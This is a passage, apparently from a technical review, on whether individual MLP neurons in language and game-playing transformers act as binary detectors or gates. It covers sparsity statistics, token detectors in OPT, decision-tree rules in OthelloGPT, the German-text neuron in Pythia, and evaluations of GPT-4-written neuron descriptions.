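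They suggest that training itself pushes neurons towards the off state, and they prove this for the start of training. Suppose a network's output is f = Σ ReLU(z_j)·v_j, where v_j is neuron j's vector of output weights, and the loss is half the squared distance between f and a target y. For a neuron i that is on, the slope of the loss with respect to its pre-activation is v_i·(f − y). Before training, the output weights are random, with mean zero, and independent of one another and of the target. Averaged over these weights, the terms that involve the target and the other neurons vanish, which leaves

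E[ ∂loss/∂z_i ] = z_i · E[ ‖v_i‖² ] > 0

Training moves z_i against this slope, which lowers z_i. At this stage, a neuron that is on adds a random vector to the output. This increases the error on average, so lowering the neuron's activation reduces the error, whatever the data are.

This proof covers only the last hidden layer. Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) extended it to earlier layers in *Bug or Feature²*. They also observed weights drifting below zero in ReLU, GELU and SiLU networks trained on random inputs and targets. The effect depends on the architecture. In a plain ReLU network trained on images, 71% of pre-activations were negative, compared with 44% in an image classifier with batch normalisation, which recentres pre-activations.

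A low firing rate can't show that a neuron's condition for turning on is meaningful. For example, a neuron with random input weights is on for 3% of its inputs, the same as the average in T5-Base, if its pre-activations are normally distributed with a mean 1.88 standard deviations below zero. Yet it turns on only when a random weighted sum is unusually large. The rate also depends on how the network is trained, as the penalty used by Cetin and colleagues shows.

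### Neurons in OPT that match tokens and positions

Better evidence comes from what the inputs that turn a neuron on have in common. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for these shared features in OPT, a family of ReLU language models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran more than 5 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, online discussions, mathematics and code through the models, and recorded only whether each neuron was on or off.

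A neuron counted as a token detector if at most five different tokens accounted for at least 95% of its "on" cases and each of those tokens turned it on at least 95% of the times the token appeared. In the terms of the predicate claim, the neuron needed a precision and a recall of at least 0.95 for the condition "the current token is one of these".

OPT-66B had 5,351 such neurons. Most detect variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather", and those in each layer mostly detect tokens that earlier layers do not. These neurons clearly satisfy the predicate claim, but they make up only about 0.2% of the model's neurons (64 layers of 36,864). The larger models also had more neurons that specialise in particular pairs or triples of tokens.

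Voita and colleagues also noticed neurons that were on only at the first few positions of a text, whatever the text was about. To find all neurons that track position, they calculated the mutual information between a neuron's on/off state and the token's position t:

I = (1/T) · Σ_t [ f_t · log(f_t / f) + (1 − f_t) · log((1 − f_t) / (1 − f)) ]

Here f_t is how often the neuron is on at position t, f is how often it is on overall, and T = 2,048 is the number of positions. The result is zero if the neuron is on equally often at every position. It reaches its maximum, log 2, if the neuron is always on at half of the positions and always off at the rest. Neurons above 0.05 counted as positional. In the second layer of the 125M model, ten of them switch on and off at regular intervals, each shifted relative to the next, so that together they cover every position. The largest models have no such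 oscillating neurons.

An on/off record is enough to test the predicate claim, but only for the kinds of conditions researchers think to check. It omits the size of the activation, so it can't show whether a fixed "on" value would work as well. It also omits the neuron's effects, which Voita and colleagues studied using the output weights. They found that over 80% of token detectors add a vector that points away from the tokens that turn them on. The "weather" neuron promotes continuations such as "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather" itself. This plausibly helps turn a representation of the current token into a prediction of the next one. But adding a fixed vector does not by itself amount to routing, and the study did not force neurons on or off to see what changed.

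The pattern may not hold in other architectures. According to *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025), the neurons in gated models that remove what they detect are mostly in later layers, whereas the suppressing neurons in OPT are in early ones. Even within OPT, the 350M model is an exception. It normalises its vectors after each layer instead of before, and its neurons do not specialise in a few tokens as those of the other OPT models do.

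### Neurons that are never on

Many OPT neurons never turned on, even when Voita and colleagues increased the text to more than 20 million tokens. In some layers of the 66B model, over 70% of neurons were "dead" in this sense. All the dead neurons were in the first half of the network. They may be unable to turn on, or they may respond to something so rare that it didn't appear in the 20 million tokens. The on/off record isn't enough to tell which. Sparse models don't always have dead neurons. Li and colleagues found none in the first layer of T5-Base, even though they checked only about 410,000 tokens.

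Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, tracked neurons during the training of a six-layer model with 32,768 neurons per layer. In the first layer of the trained model, 4.1% of neurons were on for the average token, and only 13.3% were on at least once in 8,192 tokens. In the last layer, 3.0% were on for the average token, but 95.6% were on at least once. Layers with similar average firing rates can therefore use either a small group of neurons that are often on or a large group that are each rarely on. Wild and Anderson suggest that the last layers are closer to a binary code, where the information is in which neurons are on, and that the first layer is closer to a continuous code. The firing rates are consistent with this idea but aren't a test of it, because the sizes of the activations could still matter in the last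 layers.

The usual explanation for dead neurons is that an unlucky update permanently pushes a neuron's pre-activations below zero. Wild and Anderson doubt this, because few neurons turned off in the first 8,000 steps, when the learning rate was highest, and many did soon afterwards. At step 50,000 of a million, they permanently zeroed every neuron that was off throughout a batch, about 30% of the total. This did not reduce accuracy, whereas zeroing the same share of neurons at random ruined the model. When they trained a new model with only as many neurons per layer as the first had used, a similar share went unused and the model performed worse, so the first model's dead neurons were not simply surplus.

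The optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, can also cause neurons to die. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) shows that the popular optimiser Muon can give some neurons persistently tiny updates until they contribute almost nothing. Making the updates equally large for all neurons in a layer prevents this. At least some dead neurons are therefore products of the training method rather than detectors for rare patterns. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports consistently few dead neurons in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and suggests that their activation function, SiLU, is the reason.

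### Selectivity and model size

The number of token detectors in OPT grows with model size. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, found a similar trend without specifying any condition in advance. They ran the same text through models from different families, including OPT, Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5, and looked for pairs of neurons in different models that were each other's closest match by correlation. The number of these "Rosetta neurons" grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent of about 0.5 to 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls by about 60%.

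Rosetta neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the other neurons did not. A neuron is selective in this sense if its output weights align with only a few vocabulary tokens, so selectivity describes what the neuron adds rather than when it is on. Dravid and colleagues explain both trends through superposition. In a larger model, more of the most useful features each have a neuron that represents little else, but the number of minor features that share neurons grows even faster.

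In one test of a neuron's inputs, they ranked functions written in several programming languages by how strongly they activated one Rosetta neuron in Pythia-6.9B. They then selected functions from the top of the ranking until they had as much text as the JavaScript part of the collection. The selection matched the real JavaScript functions with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.98. Another neuron that was active on JavaScript, but had no counterpart in other models, scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of a random selection. A few strong examples are therefore not enough to establish what a neuron detects. Even the first neuron has no obvious "on" state, because Pythia uses GELU and the cut-off came from the known amount of JavaScript.

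### Effective sparsity with smooth activation functions

Models with GELU or SiLU have almost no exact zeros, so researchers measure how many activations they can set to zero without much harm. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) kept the largest activations for each token until their absolute values added up to a chosen fraction of the total, and zeroed the rest. The table shows the highest share of zeros at which models kept at least 99% of their average accuracy. All four models have gated layers. The last column is for a neuron's full activation, which is the gate times the second sum.

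| Model | Input to the MLP layer | Gates | Gates times second sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 29% | 23% | 50% |
| Gemma3-27B | 51% | 53% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 28% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48% | 37% | 61% |

Larger models tend to tolerate having more values set to zero, which resembles the trend in ReLU models. But the layer's input, which has no gates and no off state, tolerates about as many zeros as the gates do, or more. Much of this sparsity may therefore mean only that a long list of numbers contains many small ones. The method also ignores signs, so it can keep a large negative value and discard a small positive one.

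Shvetsov and colleagues found that in a GPT-style model with 124 million parameters, 89.3% of pre-activations were negative with GELU and 89.0% with ReLU. With GELU, a negative pre-activation doesn't necessarily mean that the gate is shut, and the small negative outputs may have structure of their own. Still, when they switched a trained image classifier from GELU to ReLU and trained it for one more epoch, 74% of its activations became exactly zero, and accuracy fell only from 70.30% to 70.15%.

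## Neurons that follow board rules in a network trained on Othello

Voita and colleagues could score OPT neurons only against conditions they had thought to check, such as the current token or its position. In a board game, a program can compute the exact state of the board after every move, so researchers can score a large set of conditions without human labels. They have done this with OthelloGPT, a small GELU transformer, and found many neurons that short rules describe accurately. Turning these neurons off usually weakens the network's prediction without removing it.

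### A network that predicts legal moves

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced OthelloGPT, which predicts the next move from only the list of moves so far. Its creators trained it to make legal moves, not good ones. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) studied a version with 25.3 million parameters, trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, with 2,048 MLP neurons each. When they had it generate 1,000 games, 885 contained no illegal moves.

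OthelloGPT is never given the board as input, but researchers can read the board's state from the model's residual stream vector. They use a linear probe, a classifier that uses only weighted sums of the vector's coordinates, to tell whether a square is empty, "mine" (held by the player about to move) or "theirs". After layer 5, a probe trained by Cao and colleagues classified 99.4% of squares correctly. An MLP neuron also computes a weighted sum of this vector, so it has direct access to the same information.

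The activation function lets a neuron compute an AND of several facts about the board, which a weighted sum can't do by itself. Suppose three facts each contribute 1 if true and 0 if false. If the neuron gives each a weight of 6 and has a bias of −15, its pre-activation is 3 when all three facts hold and −3 or lower otherwise. GELU outputs about 3 in the first case and about 0 in the others.

### A neuron that responds to a move on A4

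*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* works out the rule of L1N421 (neuron 421 in layer 1) from 50 games. If a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The four squares form a line from the edge of the board. Any discs the move flips take the mover's colour, which counts as "theirs" because it is now the other player's turn.

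The study started from a position where the probe's reading of C4 went from undecided to "theirs" between layers 0 and 1. L1N421 contributed about 37% of that change, and about 60% of its activation came from the move on A4. The rule therefore explains only 20% to 25% of the change, even in the example that led to its discovery.

When a player took A4, the neuron was on in 44 of the 50 games. It was off in the six games where B4 or C4 was still empty, as the rule requires. But in seven of the 44 games, B4 or C4 was "mine", so the neuron pushed the representation the wrong way and the network took longer to settle on the right answer. In this small sample of A4 moves, the condition "B4 and C4 are occupied", which describes when the neuron is on, has a precision of 100%. The condition the network needs to compute, "B4 and C4 are now theirs", has a precision of 84%.

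Part of the condition comes from another neuron, L0N377. In the five games where B4 was empty when a player took A4, L0N377 was on and lowered L1N421's pre-activation enough to keep that neuron off. One neuron's state therefore seems to control another's, which would be a small case of routing. However, this is inferred from weights and activations, and neither neuron was forced on or off to test it.

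### Turning a decision tree into a rule

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such rules automatically. They built on a 2024 report in which Lin and colleagues proposed that OthelloGPT works out the board with a "bag of heuristics", many local rules whose contributions add up, instead of one general procedure. The rule for A4, for example, does not carry over to equivalent lines elsewhere on the board. Relying on local rules is plausible for a network with eight layers, which can't replay up to 60 moves one after another.

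Lin and colleagues also found 610 neurons that detect patterns that make a particular move legal, with F1 scores above 0.99. Ablating such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the move's probability by 1.5% on average. Ablating them in layer 7 raised it by 15%, so a neuron that detects a legal move may suppress that move.

Singh and colleagues described each position with 320 yes-or-no features. For each of the 64 squares, these record whether it is mine, theirs or empty, whether it was the last move, and whether its disc has just flipped. For each neuron, they fitted decision trees to positions from 6,000 games. A decision tree checks one feature at a time, following a path that depends on the results and ends at a leaf, which gives the prediction. They allowed at most four checks per path.

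Singh and colleagues fitted two kinds of decision tree. A binary tree predicts whether the neuron is on, defined as an activation above 10% of its maximum in the training games. If the maximum is 3, the threshold is 0.3. A GELU neuron reaches that activation at z ≈ 0.45, where it passes only about two thirds of its input. A regression tree predicts the activation itself. They divided its leaves into on and off using Otsu's threshold, the cut that minimizes the variance within the two groups.

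Here is an invented example for a neuron that detects when C0 is a legal move along the diagonal C0, D1, E2, F3:

| Path through the tree | Predicted activation |
|---|---|
| C0 not empty | 0.0 |
| C0 empty, D1 not theirs | 0.1 |
| C0 empty, D1 theirs, E2 theirs, F3 not mine | 0.2 |
| C0 empty, D1 theirs, E2 theirs, F3 mine | 2.0 |
| C0 empty, D1 theirs, E2 not theirs, E2 empty | 0.1 |
| C0 empty, D1 theirs, E2 not theirs, E2 not empty | 2.4 |

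If every leaf covers equally many positions, Otsu's threshold falls between 0.2 and 2.0. The squared deviations from the two group means then add up to 0.10. Moving the 2.0 leaf into the lower group would raise the total to 2.91. Two leaves are therefore on, and each gives an AND of the answers along its path. In the last row, a square that is neither theirs nor empty must be mine, so "E2 not theirs, E2 not empty" becomes "E2 mine". Joining the two paths with OR gives the neuron's rule:

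(C0 empty AND D1 theirs AND E2 mine) OR (C0 empty AND D1 theirs AND E2 theirs AND F3 mine)

The first half covers a trapped line of one disc, and the second half covers a trapped line of two. A line of three would need a fifth condition, but a tree of this depth can test at most four.

### How many neurons fit a rule

In layer 5, the regression trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation (R² > 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. The trees did better than lasso, a linear regression that keeps only a few features, and the binary trees did better than RIPPER, an older algorithm that learns if-then rules. Lasso's weaker results make sense if these neurons compute ANDs, because a linear model has to give D1 the same effect whether or not C0 is empty.

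A tree could still predict a neuron's activation from features that only correlate with the ones the neuron uses. To check for this, Singh and colleagues compared each neuron's input weights with the probe's directions for the state of each square. This comparison shows which squares the neuron takes input from. The trees' most important features matched these squares better than those of lasso or RIPPER did.

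They then ran OthelloGPT with the well-predicted neurons in several layers replaced by their trees. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, and its output probabilities changed little. Fixing the same neurons at their means sharply reduced performance, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore capture most of what the rest of the network uses from these neurons.

This supports the predicate claim much more strongly than the binarisation claim. A tree with four questions per path can have 16 leaves, each with its own predicted activation, so the replacements could still pass on differences in activation size among "on" neurons. A test of binarisation would assign one value to all "on" leaves and another to all "off" leaves.

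### Turning off the neurons behind one move

To test the rules causally, Singh and colleagues chose two three-square patterns for each of the 60 playable squares. Each pattern makes a move there legal, one along a diagonal and the other along a row or column. They randomly picked one pattern as the target and used the other as the control, then zeroed the neurons whose rules the target satisfies. If the rules are right, this should make the move less likely where only the target pattern makes it legal, and have much less effect where only the control pattern does.

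| Effect on the move | Target, all 60 squares | Control, all 60 squares | Target, 48 squares | Control, 48 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in logit | 1.61 | 0.72 | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Average fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Probability below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.76% |

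A logit is the score that the network converts into a probability. The 48 squares exclude the 12 around the centre, which Singh and colleagues left out after seeing weaker results there, so the tenfold difference in the last row (7.7% against 0.76%) is probably inflated. Over all 60 squares, it is about fourfold. Either way, the neurons affect the moves that their rules pick out more than they affect the same moves made legal by another line.

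The size of the absolute effect depends on the measure. With ten legal moves, each starts with a probability of about 0.1, so a fall of 0.062 removes more than half of it. A fall of 1.85 in the logit makes a move about six times less likely relative to an unaffected move. But in 92% of target cases on the 48 squares, the move kept more than 1% of its original probability, and in about two thirds it kept more than 10%. Other parts of the network must therefore also detect that the move is legal, and Singh and colleagues say they have not found all of these mechanisms.

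The neurons thus resemble votes for a move more than switches that the move depends on. Setting all the matching neurons to zero lowered the network's accuracy on legal moves only from almost 100% to 99.4% over the 60 squares, because a legal move with a reduced score usually still ranks above the illegal ones. The experiment also didn't compare turning the neurons off with halving their activations, so it can't distinguish routing from a graded signal.

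Some effects in game-playing networks are more concentrated. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained a GELU transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles. In its last MLP layer, they found 91 neurons that each turn on when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. Every cell has one or two such neurons. When two cells on a board were ready to fill, Kniazev and Fijalkow took the cell the network was about to choose and set its neurons to their mean activations. The correct digit's logit fell by 11.4, which divides its odds by about 90,000, and its probability fell by 0.59. The logit for the other cell rose slightly.

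The neurons raise the scores of all nine digits for their cell by about the same amount, which makes the network fill that cell next. They don't choose the digit, since earlier layers already rank the right one first in 98.77% of cases. This is much closer to a switch whose condition can be stated than anything in the Othello ablations, although Kniazev and Fijalkow did not test intermediate activations either.

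### Neurons without a rule

More than half of the neurons in layer 5 (1,135) fall below the 0.7 cutoff, and even a neuron just above it has almost 30% of its variance unexplained. Rules also fit worse in the earlier layers, where the network is still computing the board state. Singh and colleagues argue that trees of this depth miss conditions with five or more parts and neurons that respond to continuous quantities. They also accept that some computations may be spread across groups of neurons, in which case no single neuron would have a complete rule.

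As in the networks of Jarvis and colleagues, when a neuron is on doesn't always show what it does. Of the four neurons that best matched "the disc on G2 has just flipped", two wrote "G2 is theirs" to the residual stream, as expected. The other two had different functions related to G2.

The most direct evidence against single-neuron rules comes from Maar (2025), which Singh and colleagues discuss among the limitations of their own work. Maar studied how OthelloGPT registers that discs have flipped. Each candidate rule specified the disc at the far end of a line, the direction of the line and the number of discs to flip. Maar counted a neuron as following a rule if its average activation was at least 0.17 higher when the rule was true. For each move, Maar kept the neurons whose rules were true and fixed all the others at their mean activations.

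The remaining rule-following neurons reproduced the flips no better than a network with every neuron fixed at its mean, except in the later layers, where so many neurons matched a rule that few were fixed. Maar removed nearly everything else to test whether these neurons are enough. This is a harder test than the ablations by Singh and colleagues, which removed only the rule-following neurons and showed that those neurons contribute.

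Maar calls the result mild evidence, because the experiment covered one family of rules and may have contained a bug. Singh and colleagues answer that these flipping mechanisms are not rule-based and lie outside the scope of their method. Their claim therefore applies largely to neurons that detect legal moves once the board state is known, and does not explain how the network computes that state.

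### Rules for learned features

If neurons without a rule are mixtures of several simple conditions, separating the mixtures should reveal more rules. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tried this on a six-layer network for a 6×6 board. He replaced each MLP layer with a transcoder, an auxiliary network trained to do the layer's job with a few active features out of 8,192. Each feature has a hard gate with a learned threshold θ:

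h = z · 1[z > θ]

Zhang then fitted decision trees with up to ten questions per path, using about 700 properties of the board and move history. The table shows how well the trees predicted whether each transcoder feature was on.

| Layer | Features analysed | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 258 | 58.1% | 85% |
| 1 | 444 | 16.7% | 76% |
| 2 | 647 | 10.4% | 68% |
| 3 | 896 | 4.9% | 49% |
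| 4 | 542 | 4.1% | 58% |
| 5 | 2,938 | 1.8% | 71% |

Many features in layer 0 have one-line rules, such as "nobody has played on square 8". In the last layer, most of the trees that score above 0.90 are too deep and complex for a person to understand.

Zhang argues that superposition kept Singh and colleagues' trees for raw neurons to an R² of about 0.8, and that sparse features remove this limit. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because R² measures how well a tree predicts the size of an activation, while F1 here measures only how well it predicts whether a feature is on. Zhang also fitted the trees for sparse features to samples with equal numbers of on and off positions. On such a sample, a rule that catches every on position and wrongly includes 1% of off positions has an F1 of 0.995. If the feature is on in only 1% of real positions, about half of the same rule's positive predictions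 are wrong.

The two methods also find readable rules in different layers. In Zhang's network, the first layer has the highest share of features that fit a rule, whereas in OthelloGPT the neurons of layers 5 and 6 fit rules best. Superposition may explain part of this difference. OthelloGPT has 16,384 MLP neurons, and only 1,036 line patterns can make a move legal, so it has room for neurons dedicated to single patterns. Zhang's network has 3,072 neurons and was trained on a smaller board. Language models have far more to represent, so readable neurons may be less common in them than in OthelloGPT.

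In layer 0, Zhang swapped the activations of the features for "the last move was 32" and "the last move was 18". The total probability of moves that are legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of the one move legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%, so the later layers continued as if the other move had been played. This fits the routing claim better than the ablations in OthelloGPT do, but all of Zhang's interventions used a single game, and the gates belong to the transcoder rather than to the network's own neurons.

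## Neurons described in words: the German-text neuron and GPT-2 XL

A program can work out the state of every square on an Othello board but can't list everything that might matter in a sentence, so researchers usually propose a description in words of what turns on a language model's neuron and then test it. "German text" describes one neuron in Pythia 70M, a small GELU model, unusually well, and later layers complete certain German phrases only when that neuron is on. Few descriptions are as accurate. Those that GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL are often wrong, even when they do well on the test designed for them.

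### A neuron that separates German from English

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported neurons that respond to a kind of text rather than to a particular word, including language neurons in Pythia 70M and neurons for computer code in Pythia 1B. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues studied one of them, L3N669, in detail in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023). L3N669 is neuron 669 in layer 3 of Pythia 70M, whose six layers are numbered 0 to 5.

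They collected 10,000 of the neuron's activations on German text and 10,000 on English text. They then fitted a logistic regression, a simple classifier, with the activation a as its only input:

P(German) = 1 / (1 + e^−(αa + β))

Because this probe has one input, it is a threshold that predicts German when a is on one side of −β/α and English when it is on the other. Quirke and colleagues fitted α and β to 16,000 of the activations and tested the probe on the other 4,000, where it reached an F1 score of 0.97. If precision and recall were both 0.97, the probe would miss about 60 of 2,000 German examples and label about 60 English ones as German.

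This is strong evidence for the predicate claim, but only for distinguishing German from English. A neuron that was also on for Dutch would score equally well. The even split between the languages raises the score too, as it did in Zhang's balanced samples. The score does not establish the two-regime claim, because the probe puts its threshold wherever it best separates the two languages, which need not be where GELU changes from shut to open.

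### German phrases that depend on the neuron

To test whether the model uses the neuron, Quirke and colleagues fixed its activation at its mean on English text, which effectively turns it off on German text. The loss on German text rose by more than 10%. If the loss started at 3, a 10% rise would multiply perplexity by about 1.35.

The neuron can affect the prediction by two routes. Its output vector stays in the residual stream and directly affects the token scores that the model computes from the stream at the final step. Layers 4 and 5 also read the vector, which may change what they compute. To measure the direct effect, Quirke and colleagues ran the model normally and saved what the later layers computed. They then ran it again with the neuron ablated but fixed the later layers at their saved values, so that only the direct route could change. To measure the indirect effect, they left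 the neuron intact and fixed the later layers at their values from an ablated run.

Both effects were large on German text. The direct effect comes from the neuron's output vector, which raises the scores of common German tokens and leaves those of common English tokens almost unchanged. This requires no routing, because the neuron only adds a fixed vector.

The neuron also has an indirect effect, through the later layers. Quirke and colleagues looked for trigrams (sequences of three tokens) that the model normally predicts well but predicts badly without the neuron, mainly because of changes in those layers. To check that the trigram itself was responsible, they placed each one after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most frequent in German. Ablating L3N669 more than doubled the loss on the 189 trigrams they kept, and the increase came from the indirect effect. The later layers recognise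 these trigrams and predict how they continue, but only if the German neuron is on.

In an invented example of how this could work, a later neuron has a bias of −6, the start of a phrase adds 4 to its pre-activation z, and the German neuron adds another 4 when it is on. With both, z is 2 and GELU outputs 1.95. With the phrase alone, z is −2 and the output is −0.05, so the phrase has almost no effect on what follows unless the German neuron is on.

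This is the best evidence so far for routing by a single neuron in a language model, but it doesn't show how much the size of the activation matters while the neuron is on, because Quirke and colleagues compared only the normal activation with the English mean. The size does matter in the example, where halving the German neuron's activation brings z to 0 and shuts the later neuron off, while doubling it brings z to 6 and triples the output. A neuron like this would both switch the later neuron on or off and affect the size of its output.

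They also selected trigrams that depend on the neuron, and they do not claim that German phrases in general depend on it. One neuron represents "German", but the detectors for the phrases do not align with individual neurons, so single-neuron gates make up only part of the mechanism.

### Accurate detectors that hardly matter

Pythia's developers saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model from throughout training, so Quirke and colleagues could see when each part appeared. The model learned almost all the trigrams at around checkpoint 10, and the German neuron reached an F1 of 0.9 by checkpoint 13. At checkpoint 20, ablating the neuron raised the loss on German text by only 0.4%, compared with more than 10% at checkpoint 100. For a while, the model had an accurate German detector and could complete the German phrases, but it did not use the detector to complete them.

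The connection formed gradually and did not noticeably improve the model's predictions of these phrases. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the connection reduces interference from superposition. If phrase detectors share neurons with other features, unrelated text may partly activate them, and making them depend on the German neuron would keep them inactive on English text.

Other neurons besides L3N669 also detected German accurately. During training, 229 neurons, almost 2% of the model's MLP neurons, reached an F1 above 0.85 for German against English. Most of them did so around checkpoint 10 and had lost the ability by checkpoint 15. When Quirke and colleagues ablated them one at a time, most had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language. F1 scores alone therefore could not show which of these neurons mattered most.

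Ablating the neurons one at a time may understate their combined effect, because the remaining detectors could supply the same information. It is also unclear why the detectors appeared suddenly. They emerged during a general jump in the model's abilities, which may have been a side effect of raising the learning rate at the start of training.

### Testing a description in both directions

"German text" was a guess that researchers could check by hand. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated both the guessing and the checking. They used GPT-4 to write descriptions of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a GELU model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 then used each description to predict the neuron's activations on ten pieces of text, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual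 activations. Only about 1,700 descriptions scored 0.8 or more.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 of these top descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. In what they call the observational mode, a description E makes a claim about every input q:

a(q) > 0 if and only if q matches E

GELU's output is positive exactly when its input is positive, so a neuron here counts as on whenever its gate is more than half open, even if its activation is very small.

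The claim is wrong if some matching inputs fail to turn the neuron on, or if other inputs do turn it on. To test for the first error, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words or phrases that fit the description. To test for the second, they searched a large body of text for passages that turned the neuron on and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those passages fit the description.

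One neuron had the description "days of the week". It was on for weekdays after the word "on", as in "on Wednesday", but not for weekdays elsewhere in a sentence. It was also on for names such as "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". Suppose that a test set has ten sentences with weekdays, six of them after "on", and six more with "on Google" or "on Facebook". The neuron is then on for 12 sentences, and the description fits six of those:

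- The neuron is on for 6 of the 10 matching sentences, or 0.60.
- The description fits 6 of the 12 sentences that turn the neuron on, or 0.50.
- The F1 score is 2 × 6 / (10 + 12) = 0.55.

The real averages were close to these invented ones. On average, the neurons were on for 64% of the inputs that matched their descriptions, and the descriptions matched 50% of the inputs that turned the neurons on. The average F1 was 0.56. Huang and colleagues call 0.64 the precision and 0.50 the recall, because they treat the description as a prediction of the neuron's state. The names swap if the neuron is treated as a detector of the described condition, but F1 stays the same. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that published work uses both conventions.

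Some errors suggest a better description. A neuron labelled "small or minor changes" was about as active on "drastic" and "major" as on "negligible" and "minor", so it may detect words for the size of a change. Among 100 descriptions with errors of this kind, at least six involved opposites. More often, the neuron was on for something coherent but unrelated to its description, as expected under superposition.

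The strict threshold at zero is not the main problem. In a second version of the test, Huang and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations, which for a single neuron mostly means choosing a better threshold. They also gave the probe several neurons with similar descriptions, and compared the results with neurons chosen at random:

| Neurons used | F1, neurons matched by description | F1, random neurons |
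|---|---|---|
| 1, threshold at zero | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 1, with probe | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2, with probe | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4, with probe | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16, with probe | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Moving the threshold raised the score only from 0.56 to 0.60. A probe using 16 neurons whose descriptions fit the concept did barely better than one using 16 random neurons, so a probe can recover much of this information from almost any small group of neurons.

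The original scoring method missed these errors because it rarely tested for them. Suppose a neuron is on only for "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strongest examples all contain "2000". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random examples does is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the description can get a perfect score even though the neuron is off for "2001".

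### Swapping activations between inputs

Huang and colleagues also tested whether a neuron affects the model's output in the way its description implies. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. In an interchange intervention, they run the model on this prompt but replace the neuron's activation with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change to 2001.

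Huang and colleagues built tasks of this kind for six concepts, including numbers, places and people's names, and first checked that GPT-2 XL could solve them. They then swapped the activations of many neurons at once, starting with those whose descriptions matched the concept most confidently. On most tasks, this changed the answer about as often as swapping randomly chosen neurons did. It worked better than random for numbers, but still much worse than a simple method that ignored the descriptions and chose neurons whose activations correlated with the concept. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted.

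These results are strong evidence against using the descriptions to choose which neurons to edit, but weaker evidence against the neurons being gates. The two prompts in each pair contained different strings that both fit the description, such as two different years. A perfect gate for "this is a year" would be on for both, so swapping its activations would change nothing, even if the model depended on the gate. A neuron can therefore pass the test only if it distinguishes among the inputs its description covers. Ablating the German neuron tested for a gate more directly, because it set the neuron to its typical value on non-German text.

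### Where to put the threshold

If a neuron counts as on whenever its activation is above zero, firing rates can differ between neurons. Another common method fixes the rate in advance. Oikarinen and colleagues count a neuron as on for the fraction α of inputs that activate it most, and off for the rest. At α = 0.05, every neuron is on for 5% of inputs.

This choice alone can make a correct description look bad. Imagine a neuron whose activation is higher on French text than on anything else, in a collection that is 1% French. The description "French text" is exactly right, but its score depends on α:

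| Share counted as on | Share of "on" inputs that are French | Share of French inputs counted as on | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 100% | 20% | 0.33 |
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 5% | 20% | 100% | 0.33 |

Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that no single α is likely to suit every neuron. They compared scoring methods on neurons whose function they already knew, such as the output neurons of image classifiers, which each represent one class. With each method, they scored every pairing of neuron and description and measured how reliably the correct pairs ranked highest. Correlation, which uses the full range of activations, reached 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and F1 reached 0.81. They attribute the difference partly to the information F1 loses by reducing each activation to on or off. Most of the neurons tested were not hidden neurons, so the result may not carry over to neurons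 inside an MLP layer.

Some popular scoring methods can miss that a description is too broad, which is a worse defect than a badly placed threshold. Suppose a neuron is on for pictures of two dogs and a cat, and off for a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Someone who sees only the pictures that turn it on can't tell whether to call it a "pet" neuron or an "animal" neuron, since both fit. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 scoring methods give a lower score when a correct description is made too broad or too narrow. Five passed, including F1 and ordinary correlation. Correlation measured on a mixture of top and random examples, as in the scoring of GPT-4's descriptions, failed because it could not reliably detect descriptions that were too broad.

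### Several concepts at different activation levels

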